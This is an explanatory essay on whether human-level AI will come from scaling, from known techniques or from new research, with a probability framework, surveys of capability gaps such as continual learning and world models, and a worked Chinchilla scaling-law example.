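# Three routes to human-level AI (scaling, known techniques and new research) and how to estimate their probabilities

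## The three scenarios and what would count as each

Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as people. Leading systems are partway there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls their abilities "jagged" because they match or beat specialists on many professional and scientific tests but still fail at some basic tasks. Developers might reach human level by doing more of what they do now, with bigger budgets. They might have to add techniques that researchers have described but that leading systems do not yet use. Or they might need an idea that nobody has had.

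Which of these scenarios is true matters to forecasters because different things determine how long each would take. Budgets and chip supply set the pace of scaling, and both follow trends that a forecaster can extend. Getting a published technique to work in a large system takes engineering of uncertain difficulty. If a new idea is needed, there is no schedule for finding it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the more common name for roughly the same target as human-level AI.

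### How a leading model is built

The core of a leading system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A training program runs the network on examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to make those mistakes smaller, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Most leading networks are transformers, a design in which a mechanism called attention picks out which parts of the input matter most.

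*Pretraining* comes first. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program corrects the model's weights by comparing the prediction with the actual fragment. Because the answers are already in the text, developers need no human labels and can use much of what people have put online. DeepMind trained its 2022 language model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion such fragments. Bigger models and bigger datasets both need more *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. For some years, most of the visible progress came from growth at this stage. The 2024 textbook chapter *AI Safety 101* said that GPT-4, then one of the best language models, was made with roughly the same methods as GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the only significant difference was the size of the model and its data.

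A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or work through a problem. Developers teach it to do both with *post-training*. They train the model further on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's many attempts at a task receive scores and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Human raters can provide the scores, or a program can check the answer to a maths problem or a piece of code.

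Developers can also use compute after training. A model that writes pages of intermediate steps before it answers uses more of this *inference compute* than one that answers at once, and it tends to do better on hard questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in the initial training.

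The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. It can make a very large difference to performance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports the model's 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like worlds. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard setup, which wipes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent with a custom harness that kept its reasoning from one move to the next. A claim that "current AI cannot do X" therefore has to specify the harness as well as the model. The *recipe*, meaning the full set of methods behind leading AI systems at a stated date, includes the two stages of training, the harness and the use of inference compute.

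### One gap and three ways to close it

A *capability gap* is something people can do that the best AI systems cannot yet do, or cannot do reliably. One example is continual learning, which means lasting learning from new experience after training has ended. A new employee knows the firm far better after a year, but a released model's weights don't change, so it loses what it worked out in earlier sessions unless the harness kept notes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

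In the *scaling scenario*, developers reach human level with the present recipe and more compute, data and money. For continual learning, they might train larger models that can take in far more text at once, until a model can read a year of correspondence, notes and corrections each time it starts work. Its weights would never change, but with its whole history to read, it would perform like an experienced employee. This would count as scaling because it only extends what developers already do.

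In the *known-technique scenario*, scaling the present recipe is not enough to reach human-level AI, but adding or combining techniques already in the literature is. For example, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz 2026), Hassabis asked whether developers could combine large language models with the methods behind AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind programs that taught themselves board games and kept building on what they had learned. He left open whether those methods would work in messier settings than games. If they do, and published methods are enough to reach human-level AI, that would count as the known-technique scenario.

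In the *new-research scenario*, reaching human-level AI requires at least one idea that nobody has yet described in workable form. For example, a model with access to a year of notes might still work like a newcomer, and every published way of updating its weights on the job might damage skills it already had. Closing that gap would then require a new idea. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". When pressed to choose, he leaned towards the view that one or two big innovations are needed on top of existing ideas.

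Since human level means essentially every cognitive task, the hardest gap to close determines the scenario. If scaling closes nineteen of twenty gaps but the last needs a new idea, that counts as the new-research scenario. AI Impacts (2014), a group that researches the future of AI, argued that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill will in practice be much better at many of them. Such a system may therefore look superhuman for some time before it qualifies as human-level.

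Other writers have mostly divided the question in two, but in different ways. *AI Safety 101* describes two hypotheses from the essayist Gwern. Under strong scaling, a suitable architecture already exists and larger networks will develop the remaining abilities by themselves. Under weak scaling, compute is a main bottleneck but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece. This division separates scaling from everything else. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* groups scaling with known techniques, because it uses "current methods" to mean every technique already known. Sarma and colleagues distinguish "scaling maximalists" from "paradigm shift advocates", some of whom expect targeted innovations to be enough while others expect deep learning to run into fundamental limits. A targeted innovation may or may not already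 be published, and this difference justifies a separate scenario because researchers can list published techniques, test them and estimate what they would cost to scale up, but can't do this for ideas nobody has had.

### What "human level" takes in and leaves out

For its surveys of researchers, AI Impacts defined the target as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and requires only that the machines be feasible, not that anyone adopt them. Sarma and colleagues prefer an economic definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter: systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many domains, at least as well as people. Hassabis sets a much higher bar. He told Kantrowitz that he means all human cognitive capabilities, including the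 rarest. Proving a conjecture would not be enough, because some people can come up with a great one. He wants a system that could arrive at something like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and he also requires physical skill.

The choice moves particular gaps in or out of scope:

| Capability gap | Every task, better and more cheaply | Most economically valuable work | All human cognition, plus physical skill |
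|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job over months | In | In, if most paid work depends on it | In |
| Devising a theory like general relativity | In, if "human workers" includes the best physicists | Out | In |
| Physical dexterity | In | Depends on how much manual work "most" covers | In |
| Running costs above a human wage | In | Not specified | Out |

Human-level AI here means AI that can do "essentially every cognitive task at least as well as people". That includes learning on the job and scientific invention, but the definition sets no requirement for physical dexterity or price.

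Because the economic definition includes the word "most", a developer can meet it without closing the hardest gaps, which makes it more likely that scaling suffices. Hassabis's definition requires closing those gaps, so it shifts probability towards known techniques and new research even if nobody's beliefs about the technology change. Surveys can also define the same label differently. "High-level machine intelligence" meant every task in AI Impacts' surveys, but in Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, which also listed both known and unknown methods, it meant most professions at the level of a typical human.

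At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Seven weeks later, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported that Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. Different definitions probably account for much of that disagreement, but not for the change in Hassabis's own forecast, which was five to ten years in January under the same definition.

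The three scenarios concern only the moment when a capable system first exists, perhaps inside a single company. Sarma and colleagues distinguish that moment from wide deployment and from measurable effects on society, either of which could come much later.

### Nested scenarios and four cases

Scaling plus known techniques can do anything scaling alone can do, since a developer can always leave the techniques out. Allowing new ideas as well can only add options. For a given date, such as the end of 2040, there are therefore three nested claims: that scaling alone would suffice for human-level AI by then, that scaling plus known techniques would suffice, and that some method would suffice, possibly using new ideas. Each claim implies the next, so their probabilities, *s*, *k* and *a* respectively, satisfy *s* ≤ *k* ≤ *a*.

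People easily slip into treating these claims as rivals. Suppose a forecaster answers 30, 50 and 75 per cent (arbitrary numbers, chosen to show the arithmetic). They add up to 155 per cent, and yet there is nothing wrong with them. To get probabilities that sum to one, the forecaster takes differences:

- Scaling suffices: *s* = 30 per cent.
- Known techniques suffice but scaling alone does not: *k* − *s* = 20 per cent.
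- New research is needed and arrives in time: *a* − *k* = 25 per cent.
- Nothing sufficient arrives in time: 1 − *a* = 25 per cent.

The probabilities depend on the deadline. Bringing it forward to 2035 can only lower *s*, *k* and *a*, so it can only raise the probability that nothing arrives in time. The probabilities of the two middle cases can rise or fall, because a later deadline allows more time for new ideas to appear but also for scaling to make them unnecessary.

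The case in which human-level AI does not arrive by 2040 covers several possibilities. The missing idea might never come, or it might come in 2039, too late for anyone to build the system by 2040. There might also be no missing idea, and the money or the chips might run out. Sarma and colleagues list credit tightening, compute bottlenecks, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes of another "AI winter", a long spell of slow research. Someone can therefore give this case a high probability without believing that present methods lack something essential.

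### The reasoning models of 2024 and the freeze date

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Other developers soon released their own reasoning models. How should a forecaster in 2022 have classified such a system?

This could reasonably count as either new research or a known technique. The leading recipe of 2022 was pretraining, fine-tuning and training on human feedback. Nobody had publicly shown that reinforcement learning on checkable answers would make a language model reason at length across many subjects, and systems that did so took two more years to appear. But reinforcement learning was decades old and had already produced champion Go programs. Researchers had also used it to train language models on human feedback, and had published ways of getting those models to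 write out their steps. The known-technique scenario fits slightly better because it expressly includes new combinations of published methods.

By 2026 the question looks odd, because reasoning models are what developers normally build. In January of that year Hassabis listed "thinking" alongside pretraining and post-training when he told Kantrowitz how much headroom remained in known techniques. Building a larger reasoning model now counts as scaling. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the following month, described the methods behind reasoning systems as "new techniques", because it was comparing them with its previous edition, from January 2025. Both descriptions are right for their baselines, and within four years the same development could be classed under any of the three scenarios, depending on the baseline.

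Without a fixed baseline, believers in scaling can credit it with almost any advance, because every successful method joins the standard recipe within a year or two and its achievements then count as scaling. Even Hassabis, who separates scaling from new ideas more carefully than most, told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". A sceptic can do the reverse and call each adjustment a new idea. The list that AI Impacts compiled of arguments against current methods can be read either way. It draws on works from 1988 to 2019, but AI Impacts attaches no date to "current methods" and concedes that the term has no precise definition. Suppose a reasoning model now does something that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic whose 2018 paper is on the list, thought deep learning could not do. Readers can't tell from the list whether Marcus was wrong about the methods of 2018 or right that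 they would have to change.

A *freeze date* fixes the meaning of "present recipe" and "known technique" on a particular day. If the freeze date is 1 December 2026, the present recipe is the set of methods in leading systems on that day. A technique is known if someone had by then published a description that a competent team could build from. Techniques that meet this standard only later count as new research, even if every laboratory uses them by 2030.

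Thousands of extra reinforcement-learning tasks of a familiar kind count as scaling, because they are just more data. A method that has worked only in small models counts as a known technique, because the open question is whether it scales. The suggestion that machines should learn as children do is not a known technique, because it doesn't describe a method. Unpublished work is harder to classify. If a leading system already uses a secret method, that method is part of the recipe, even though outsiders can't see it. If the method is described only in a company's internal notes, it makes more sense to treat it as a known technique, because someone has already thought of it.

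### What would suffice and what developers will do

Whether scaling can reach human level is several questions. One is whether current methods would get there with unlimited resources. AI Impacts raises the case of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Such a machine would settle that question, but it would be too expensive to replace almost anyone at work. Knowing that scaling would work with unlimited resources also wouldn't be enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

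The four cases concern what would suffice with the money, chips and data that developers will actually have by the chosen date, rather than what would be possible at any cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running it is a separate expense. What developers can afford also changes quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report on paths beyond human level, calculates that if costs fall fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years.

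The route developers take will be a poor guide to what was necessary. No company scales a fixed recipe just to find out where it leads. If a new technique gives the same improvement as ten times the compute, developers adopt the technique, and nobody learns whether ten times the compute would have worked. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind pursues both scaling and "blue sky" ideas "with maximum force". The first human-level system, if one comes, will almost certainly use methods that were not in the recipe of December 2026, even if that recipe would have been enough.

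Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, but this does not prove that larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models. Post-training may simply have been a less expensive way to get the next improvement.

A forecaster can consistently think that the route to human-level AI will very probably include new ideas and that they are probably not needed. Anyone can settle a bet on the first claim by looking at what went into the finished system. The second is harder to settle because it is about a system nobody will have built, one that uses the unchanged December 2026 recipe on the hardware of some later year. The closest substitute is to train old and new recipes with equal compute, at a scale researchers can afford, and measure the difference in performance.

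## Arguments that something essential is missing

Researchers who doubt that scaling will be enough usually point to something that people can do and AI systems can't, and conclude that machines won't match people without a new idea. AI Impacts' list of published arguments against current methods consists largely of such abilities, including building causal models of the world, learning abstract rules, carrying lessons from one task to another and using common sense.

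The argument that a system lacks X and therefore needs a new idea has two unstated assumptions. The first is that neither scaling nor any published technique will supply X, and the second is that human-level AI requires X. AI Impacts concedes in a note that a reader could reject either one. Larger models might acquire X without anyone aiming for it, or a known technique might add it. A machine might also do the same work without X, for example by rereading a year of notes instead of learning continually.

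People who build the largest models also think that things are missing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the missing pieces included continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take in at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He also called world models, which represent how the physical world works, essential. In April he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, as Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis is nevertheless sure that large models will be a key component of human-level AI, and asks only whether they will need other components.

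Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that today's paradigm is insufficient for human-level AI. They distinguish "evolutions" of the paradigm, on which large research communities already work, from "paradigm shifts" such as completely new architectures, and think evolutions may be enough. They class continual learning as an evolution, but that doesn't settle which scenario it belongs to, because a large research community can still lack a workable idea.

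### Continual learning and memory

In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to the news site Transformer in *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, agreed that November, speaking to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever said that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning along the way. He imagines the first superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor.

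Developers can't simply keep training a model after release. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on a new task overwrites values that older skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. According to Transformer, the brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

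Continual learning needs new research only if long contexts and published ways of changing a model's weights both fall short. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Some models can already take in up to two million text fragments at once, or about 25 novels, and can search a database for more. Lambert may be right about facts and instructions, but it is less clear that reading about a skill can replace practising it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models without continual learning would still transform the world. They could do so without being human-level, since this report's definition includes learning on the job.

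Researchers have published many ways to change the weights. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three older families of methods: replaying earlier data during new training, limiting how far important weights can move, and adding capacity for each new skill. Google's more recent Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, said its results don't resolve forgetting.

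*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training shifts its probabilities for each fragment of text towards the teacher's. The aim is to teach the skill while changing the model as little as possible. The teacher's outputs were closer to the original model's (a distance of 0.68) than those of a model trained to copy the experts' answers (1.26). With self-distillation, one model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next.

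A closely related method, SDPO, has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) reported that SDPO balanced learning against forgetting better than GRPO, an established reinforcement learning method. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., July 2026) compared the two while training models on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO led early, scoring 56 per cent on maths against GRPO's 45. By the end of the sequence, its maths score had fallen to 34 per cent, close to where the model had started, and its tool-use score to 10 per cent, far below the starting point. A version whose teacher changed faster fell to near zero. GRPO gained less on maths and science but finished above the original model in every category.

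Wang and colleagues did not test the version that learns from expert demonstrations, so their result doesn't contradict that of Shenfeld and colleagues. All these methods combine published ingredients, and GRPO is already a standard way to train reasoning models. If they work at scale, known techniques or even the present recipe can close the gap. But GRPO needs answers that a program can score, which most jobs don't provide, and learning three or four subjects in sequence is much less than a year at work requires. The experiments weaken the case that continual learning needs a new idea, but they don't show that known methods are enough.

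### Learning from few examples

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Florida required its author to log 50 supervised hours of driving before getting a licence. Waymo's driving software, by contrast, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of a teenager's advantage, since it shaped human vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years. But he points out that people also learn maths and programming reliably from little data, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. He infers that people may have a better learning algorithm. This isn't conclusive, since evolution could have supplied general abilities that maths uses. Sutskever also suggests that neurons may do more computing than researchers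 think. If so, part of the human advantage comes from compute, and scaling might reduce it.

Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that reaching human level with current methods would take more data than anyone could generate or acquire. Developers have since found ways to manufacture data, for example by letting models practise in simulations, and they may also be able to use data more efficiently. In Tsvi's 2025 debate with Abram, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi doubts that human-level AI is close, while Abram thinks it may be. Abram points to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the architecture and repeating the data more often, they reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Known methods can therefore save a great deal of data, but GPT-2 wrote far worse than an adult.

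A machine needs to learn from few examples only when few exist, as with a rare disease or the habits of a particular firm. In the discussion under TsviBT's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi suggested testing whether a system could match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. He would not accept a small model that had learned from a larger model's internal activity, because the larger model would already have used the data. If a system passed using published methods, this gap would belong in the known-technique scenario. If all such methods level off far short of people, Sutskever's explanation that people have a better learning algorithm becomes the more likely one, and nobody has published such an algorithm.

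### Generalising beyond the training data

Sutskever considers poor generalisation the most fundamental problem. He gives the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. The same model may do very well on difficult tests. To explain this, he compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He says models resemble the first student because companies collect every available problem and choose their reinforcement-learning tasks partly with published tests in mind.

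In Sutskever's account, researchers tried many ideas between 2012 and 2020, then scaled one recipe from 2020 to 2025 because pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to spend money. Now the data is running out and the computers are already enormous, so he expects another age of research. He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

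Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well, so that a model can learn before it reaches the end. But these are not the missing ingredient, since he says that training without them can achieve the same results more slowly. He has ideas about what the missing principle is but declines to discuss them. If a workable version already exists inside his company, it counts as a known technique under the freeze-date rule, though outsiders have no way to assess it.

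Patel sees two possible responses to the problem of the two students. Developers could keep adding training tasks until they cover everything that matters, or they could find a method that learns more from each task. Adding tasks is scaling, and it fails only if the tasks never add up to general ability. Sutskever's examples don't establish this. They show that training on programming contests doesn't produce a good programmer, but not what training on thousands of kinds of ordinary work would produce.

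In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. His reason was that a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to score highly on almost any fixed task. By this definition, a machine could match people on every task in today's economy and still be less intelligent than they are. Such a machine would struggle with new tasks unless developers could build training for each one as it appeared. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with a custom harness suggests that present systems can learn some unfamiliar tasks, at least in game-like worlds.

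In the 2018 paper on AI Impacts' list, Marcus argued that neural networks extract statistical patterns, whereas people learn abstract rules, and that developers should combine networks with symbol manipulation. For example, a rule for reversing a list works at any length, but a learned pattern may fail on lists longer than those in training. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling had failed. His evidence included xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times the compute of its predecessor and still made elementary mistakes. He thought longer reasoning would help mainly in maths and coding, where developers can generate verified data, and would probably not work well on open-ended, real-world problems.

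The mathematical proofs that AI systems have produced since then fit the part of his prediction about maths, but they don't test the part about the open-ended world. His remedy is also less new than the phrase "genuinely new ideas" suggests. Hassabis described AlphaGo and AlphaFold to Kantrowitz as hybrid systems, and AlphaGo combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. A language model that writes a program and runs it also gets exact rules from outside the network. If hybrids are what's missing, known techniques can supply them, and the present approach already does so to some extent.

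### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. He argues that a system should learn how the world works by observing it and use that knowledge to predict the results of its own actions. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary rather than every word or pixel. It can therefore ignore details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop the approach.

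His argument holds only if predicting text can't produce a good enough model of the world. Transformer describes an experiment from 2022 that counts against this. Researchers trained a small relative of GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later experiment, transformers learned to give almost flawless driving directions for New York City, but the map implied by their internal activity contained nonsensical routes. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a sound model of the world. Both experiments used models trained on one narrow task, so they provide little evidence about systems that have learned from text, images and video together.

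Hassabis agrees that long-term planning in the real world requires world models, but he thinks video generators already have some intuitive physics. The start-up World Labs is more cautious about such generators, including its own, and says they show what a viewer would see rather than what is there. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares current systems to GPT-2. To improve as GPT-3 did, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks. Such video is scarce, so start-ups pay people to film themselves doing the laundry.

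If LeCun is right about language models, this gap fits best under known techniques, because he and others have published designs and built working versions. The gap may also matter less for human-level AI as defined here than for Hassabis's version, which includes physical skill. The definition here covers only cognitive work, so a system would have to judge whether a shelf will hold but wouldn't have to put it up.

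### Forming new concepts

Tsvi's main objection in the debate with Abram is that language models copy ideas rather than arriving at them independently, which he thinks human-level AI depends on. He calls this independent route gaining an idea "originarily", and the idea need not be new to the world. Children, he argues, mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the concept. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who founded Unreasonable Labs, has a related view. He compares a language model to a net that developers can weave more and more densely without ever closing all the holes, and wants to combine language models with symbolic methods that let a system revise its concepts after training.

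Abram replies that recombination may achieve a great deal. A model that could draw every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge would outperform experts on most questions that require expertise. Models can also infer things that nobody wrote down. In one experiment, a language model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Raemon, commenting on TsviBT's post, goes further and argues that human creativity also consists mostly of combining concepts, and that very clever people just have better building blocks and search more efficiently.

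Designing a test to decide between them has proved hard. Tsvi once proposed removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could learn to reason about the concept from examples. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, expected that a near-future reasoning model would manage this. Tsvi then conceded that he wouldn't be very surprised if one did, and that his example was confused. Physicists had worked out angular momentum well before mathematicians developed the cross product now used to define it, so it was unclear what else to delete. He still has a less tidy test, in which an AI must produce, by itself, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. Proving theorems about existing concepts would not be enough.

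The DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues makes a similar argument about an "abstraction barrier". Humans extracted concepts such as force from raw experience, and current models inherit those concepts through text. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on just as much text, but limited to pre-Newtonian science, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, starting without calculus or universal gravitation. Getting past the barrier might take a paradigm shift towards systems that form concepts from sensor data and test them in the physical world.

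This is limited evidence about human-level AI, because the report is about going *beyond* human level and suggests that the barrier could hold individual systems at around human level. The thought experiment also requires more than any individual has done, since no one living before Newton reached general relativity, and the report describes concept discovery as the work of whole societies over millennia. A fairer test would give the model the knowledge Einstein had in 1905 and have it work out the next step. The best human scientists have passed that kind of test, so the ability is within the definition of human level, but most people do without it. If models lack this ability and recombination can't replace it, this is the gap that most clearly needs new research, since nobody has published a working method for producing important concepts at will.

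### Adding up the gaps

Someone who finds each of these arguments fairly weak might still think that a new idea is probably necessary, because it takes only one gap that needs one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five gaps has a 20 per cent chance of needing a new idea. If the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one needs a new idea is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If all five have the same cause, so that all of them need a new idea or none does, the chance is 20 per cent.

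Sutskever's view is close to the common-cause case, since he suspects that unreliable generalisation causes many different failures. Mateusz, who attended a live discussion between Tsvi and Abram, argued for something closer to independence. He said that whenever a critic names a shortcoming and an optimist suggests a fix, the optimist should expect further shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Abram answered that researchers who fail can try again as often as they like. That is a good reason to expect them to succeed eventually, but it doesn't show that they will succeed with existing methods.

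### "Past barriers fell, so this one will"

The opposite inference is just as common. Abram first made a simple argument that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at human level, since GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. Tsvi pointed out that progress could stop there because the models learn mostly from human writing. Abram accepted this and offered a better argument. He said that pretraining can't take a model much past what people write, but training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can judge, and training on checkable answers raises it further.

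Some barriers have fallen. AI Impacts' list includes open-ended question answering, which language models now do routinely. In 2018 a critic could cite it as a task that had gone unsolved for decades. In the debate, Abram complained that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. A year later, Genewein and colleagues could cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by AI, many with computer-checked proofs.

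Tsvi asks what justifies expecting the remaining barriers to fall as earlier ones did. He asks readers to imagine someone who doesn't know how search engines work and sees a computer that could never write a poem suddenly produce an excellent one after a few keystrokes. That person could mistake an advance in retrieving human writing for a huge step towards understanding. Researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining barriers may be harder than the ones that fell.

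Even if the induction is sound, it doesn't favour the scaling scenario. Developers enlarged their models between 2018 and 2026, but they also repeatedly changed how they trained them, and Abram's own account of rising limits is a list of new training methods. A forecaster who finds the induction convincing should raise *a*, the probability that some method will suffice by the chosen date, but has much less reason to raise *s*, the probability that scaling alone will.

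## What scaling trends show

The scaling scenario depends on more compute, data and money continuing to produce better models. Researchers can measure part of this relationship, because a model's error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. They call a formula fitted to this curve a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 and used the results to design the language model Chinchilla.

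### How prediction error falls with compute

The formula treats a model's error as the sum of three parts:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each fragment, take the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and then take minus its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values.
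- *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of text fragments in its training data.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss that comes from limited data. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

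The last two terms together are the *reducible error*, the only part that scaling can remove.

The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and had produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

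Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times dataset size (*N* × *D*), so a developer with ten times Chinchilla's compute can increase that product tenfold. With the corrected constants, the best way to use that compute is to make the model 3.26 times larger and the dataset 3.07 times larger.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 228 billion |
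| Text fragments | 1.4 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The reducible error falls by about 34 per cent, but the total loss falls by less than 3 per cent because most of it is irreducible.

Each later tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by the same percentage. When a developer splits compute optimally, the reducible error scales as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.178 here. Halving the error therefore takes about 49 times the compute, and cutting it by 90% takes about 400,000 times.

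These figures assume that the formula still holds far beyond the runs it was fitted to, but a formula can fit the available runs well and still be wrong about much larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on the same training runs. When both were fitted to a full set of runs, they fitted almost equally well and made similar errors on much larger runs. When both were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's error on the largest runs was about six times the newer one's.

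### From prediction error to useful ability

The formula doesn't show whether a model can debug a program or plan a clinical trial. In the worked example, the probability the model typically gives the correct next fragment rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. A forecaster can't tell from that increase which capability gaps have closed.

One reason is that the loss averages over all text, including text that hardly matters. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a model that trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but the model would not become more useful. Something similar may happen once a developer has used most good books and has to add more forum comments.

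Diminishing returns in loss needn't mean diminishing returns in ability, because small improvements can have large effects. If one mistake ruins a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. The formula also leaves out post-training and inference compute.

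### METR's time horizon

Because loss is only an indirect guide to ability, many forecasters look at trends in ability itself. The trend they cite most comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs for them.

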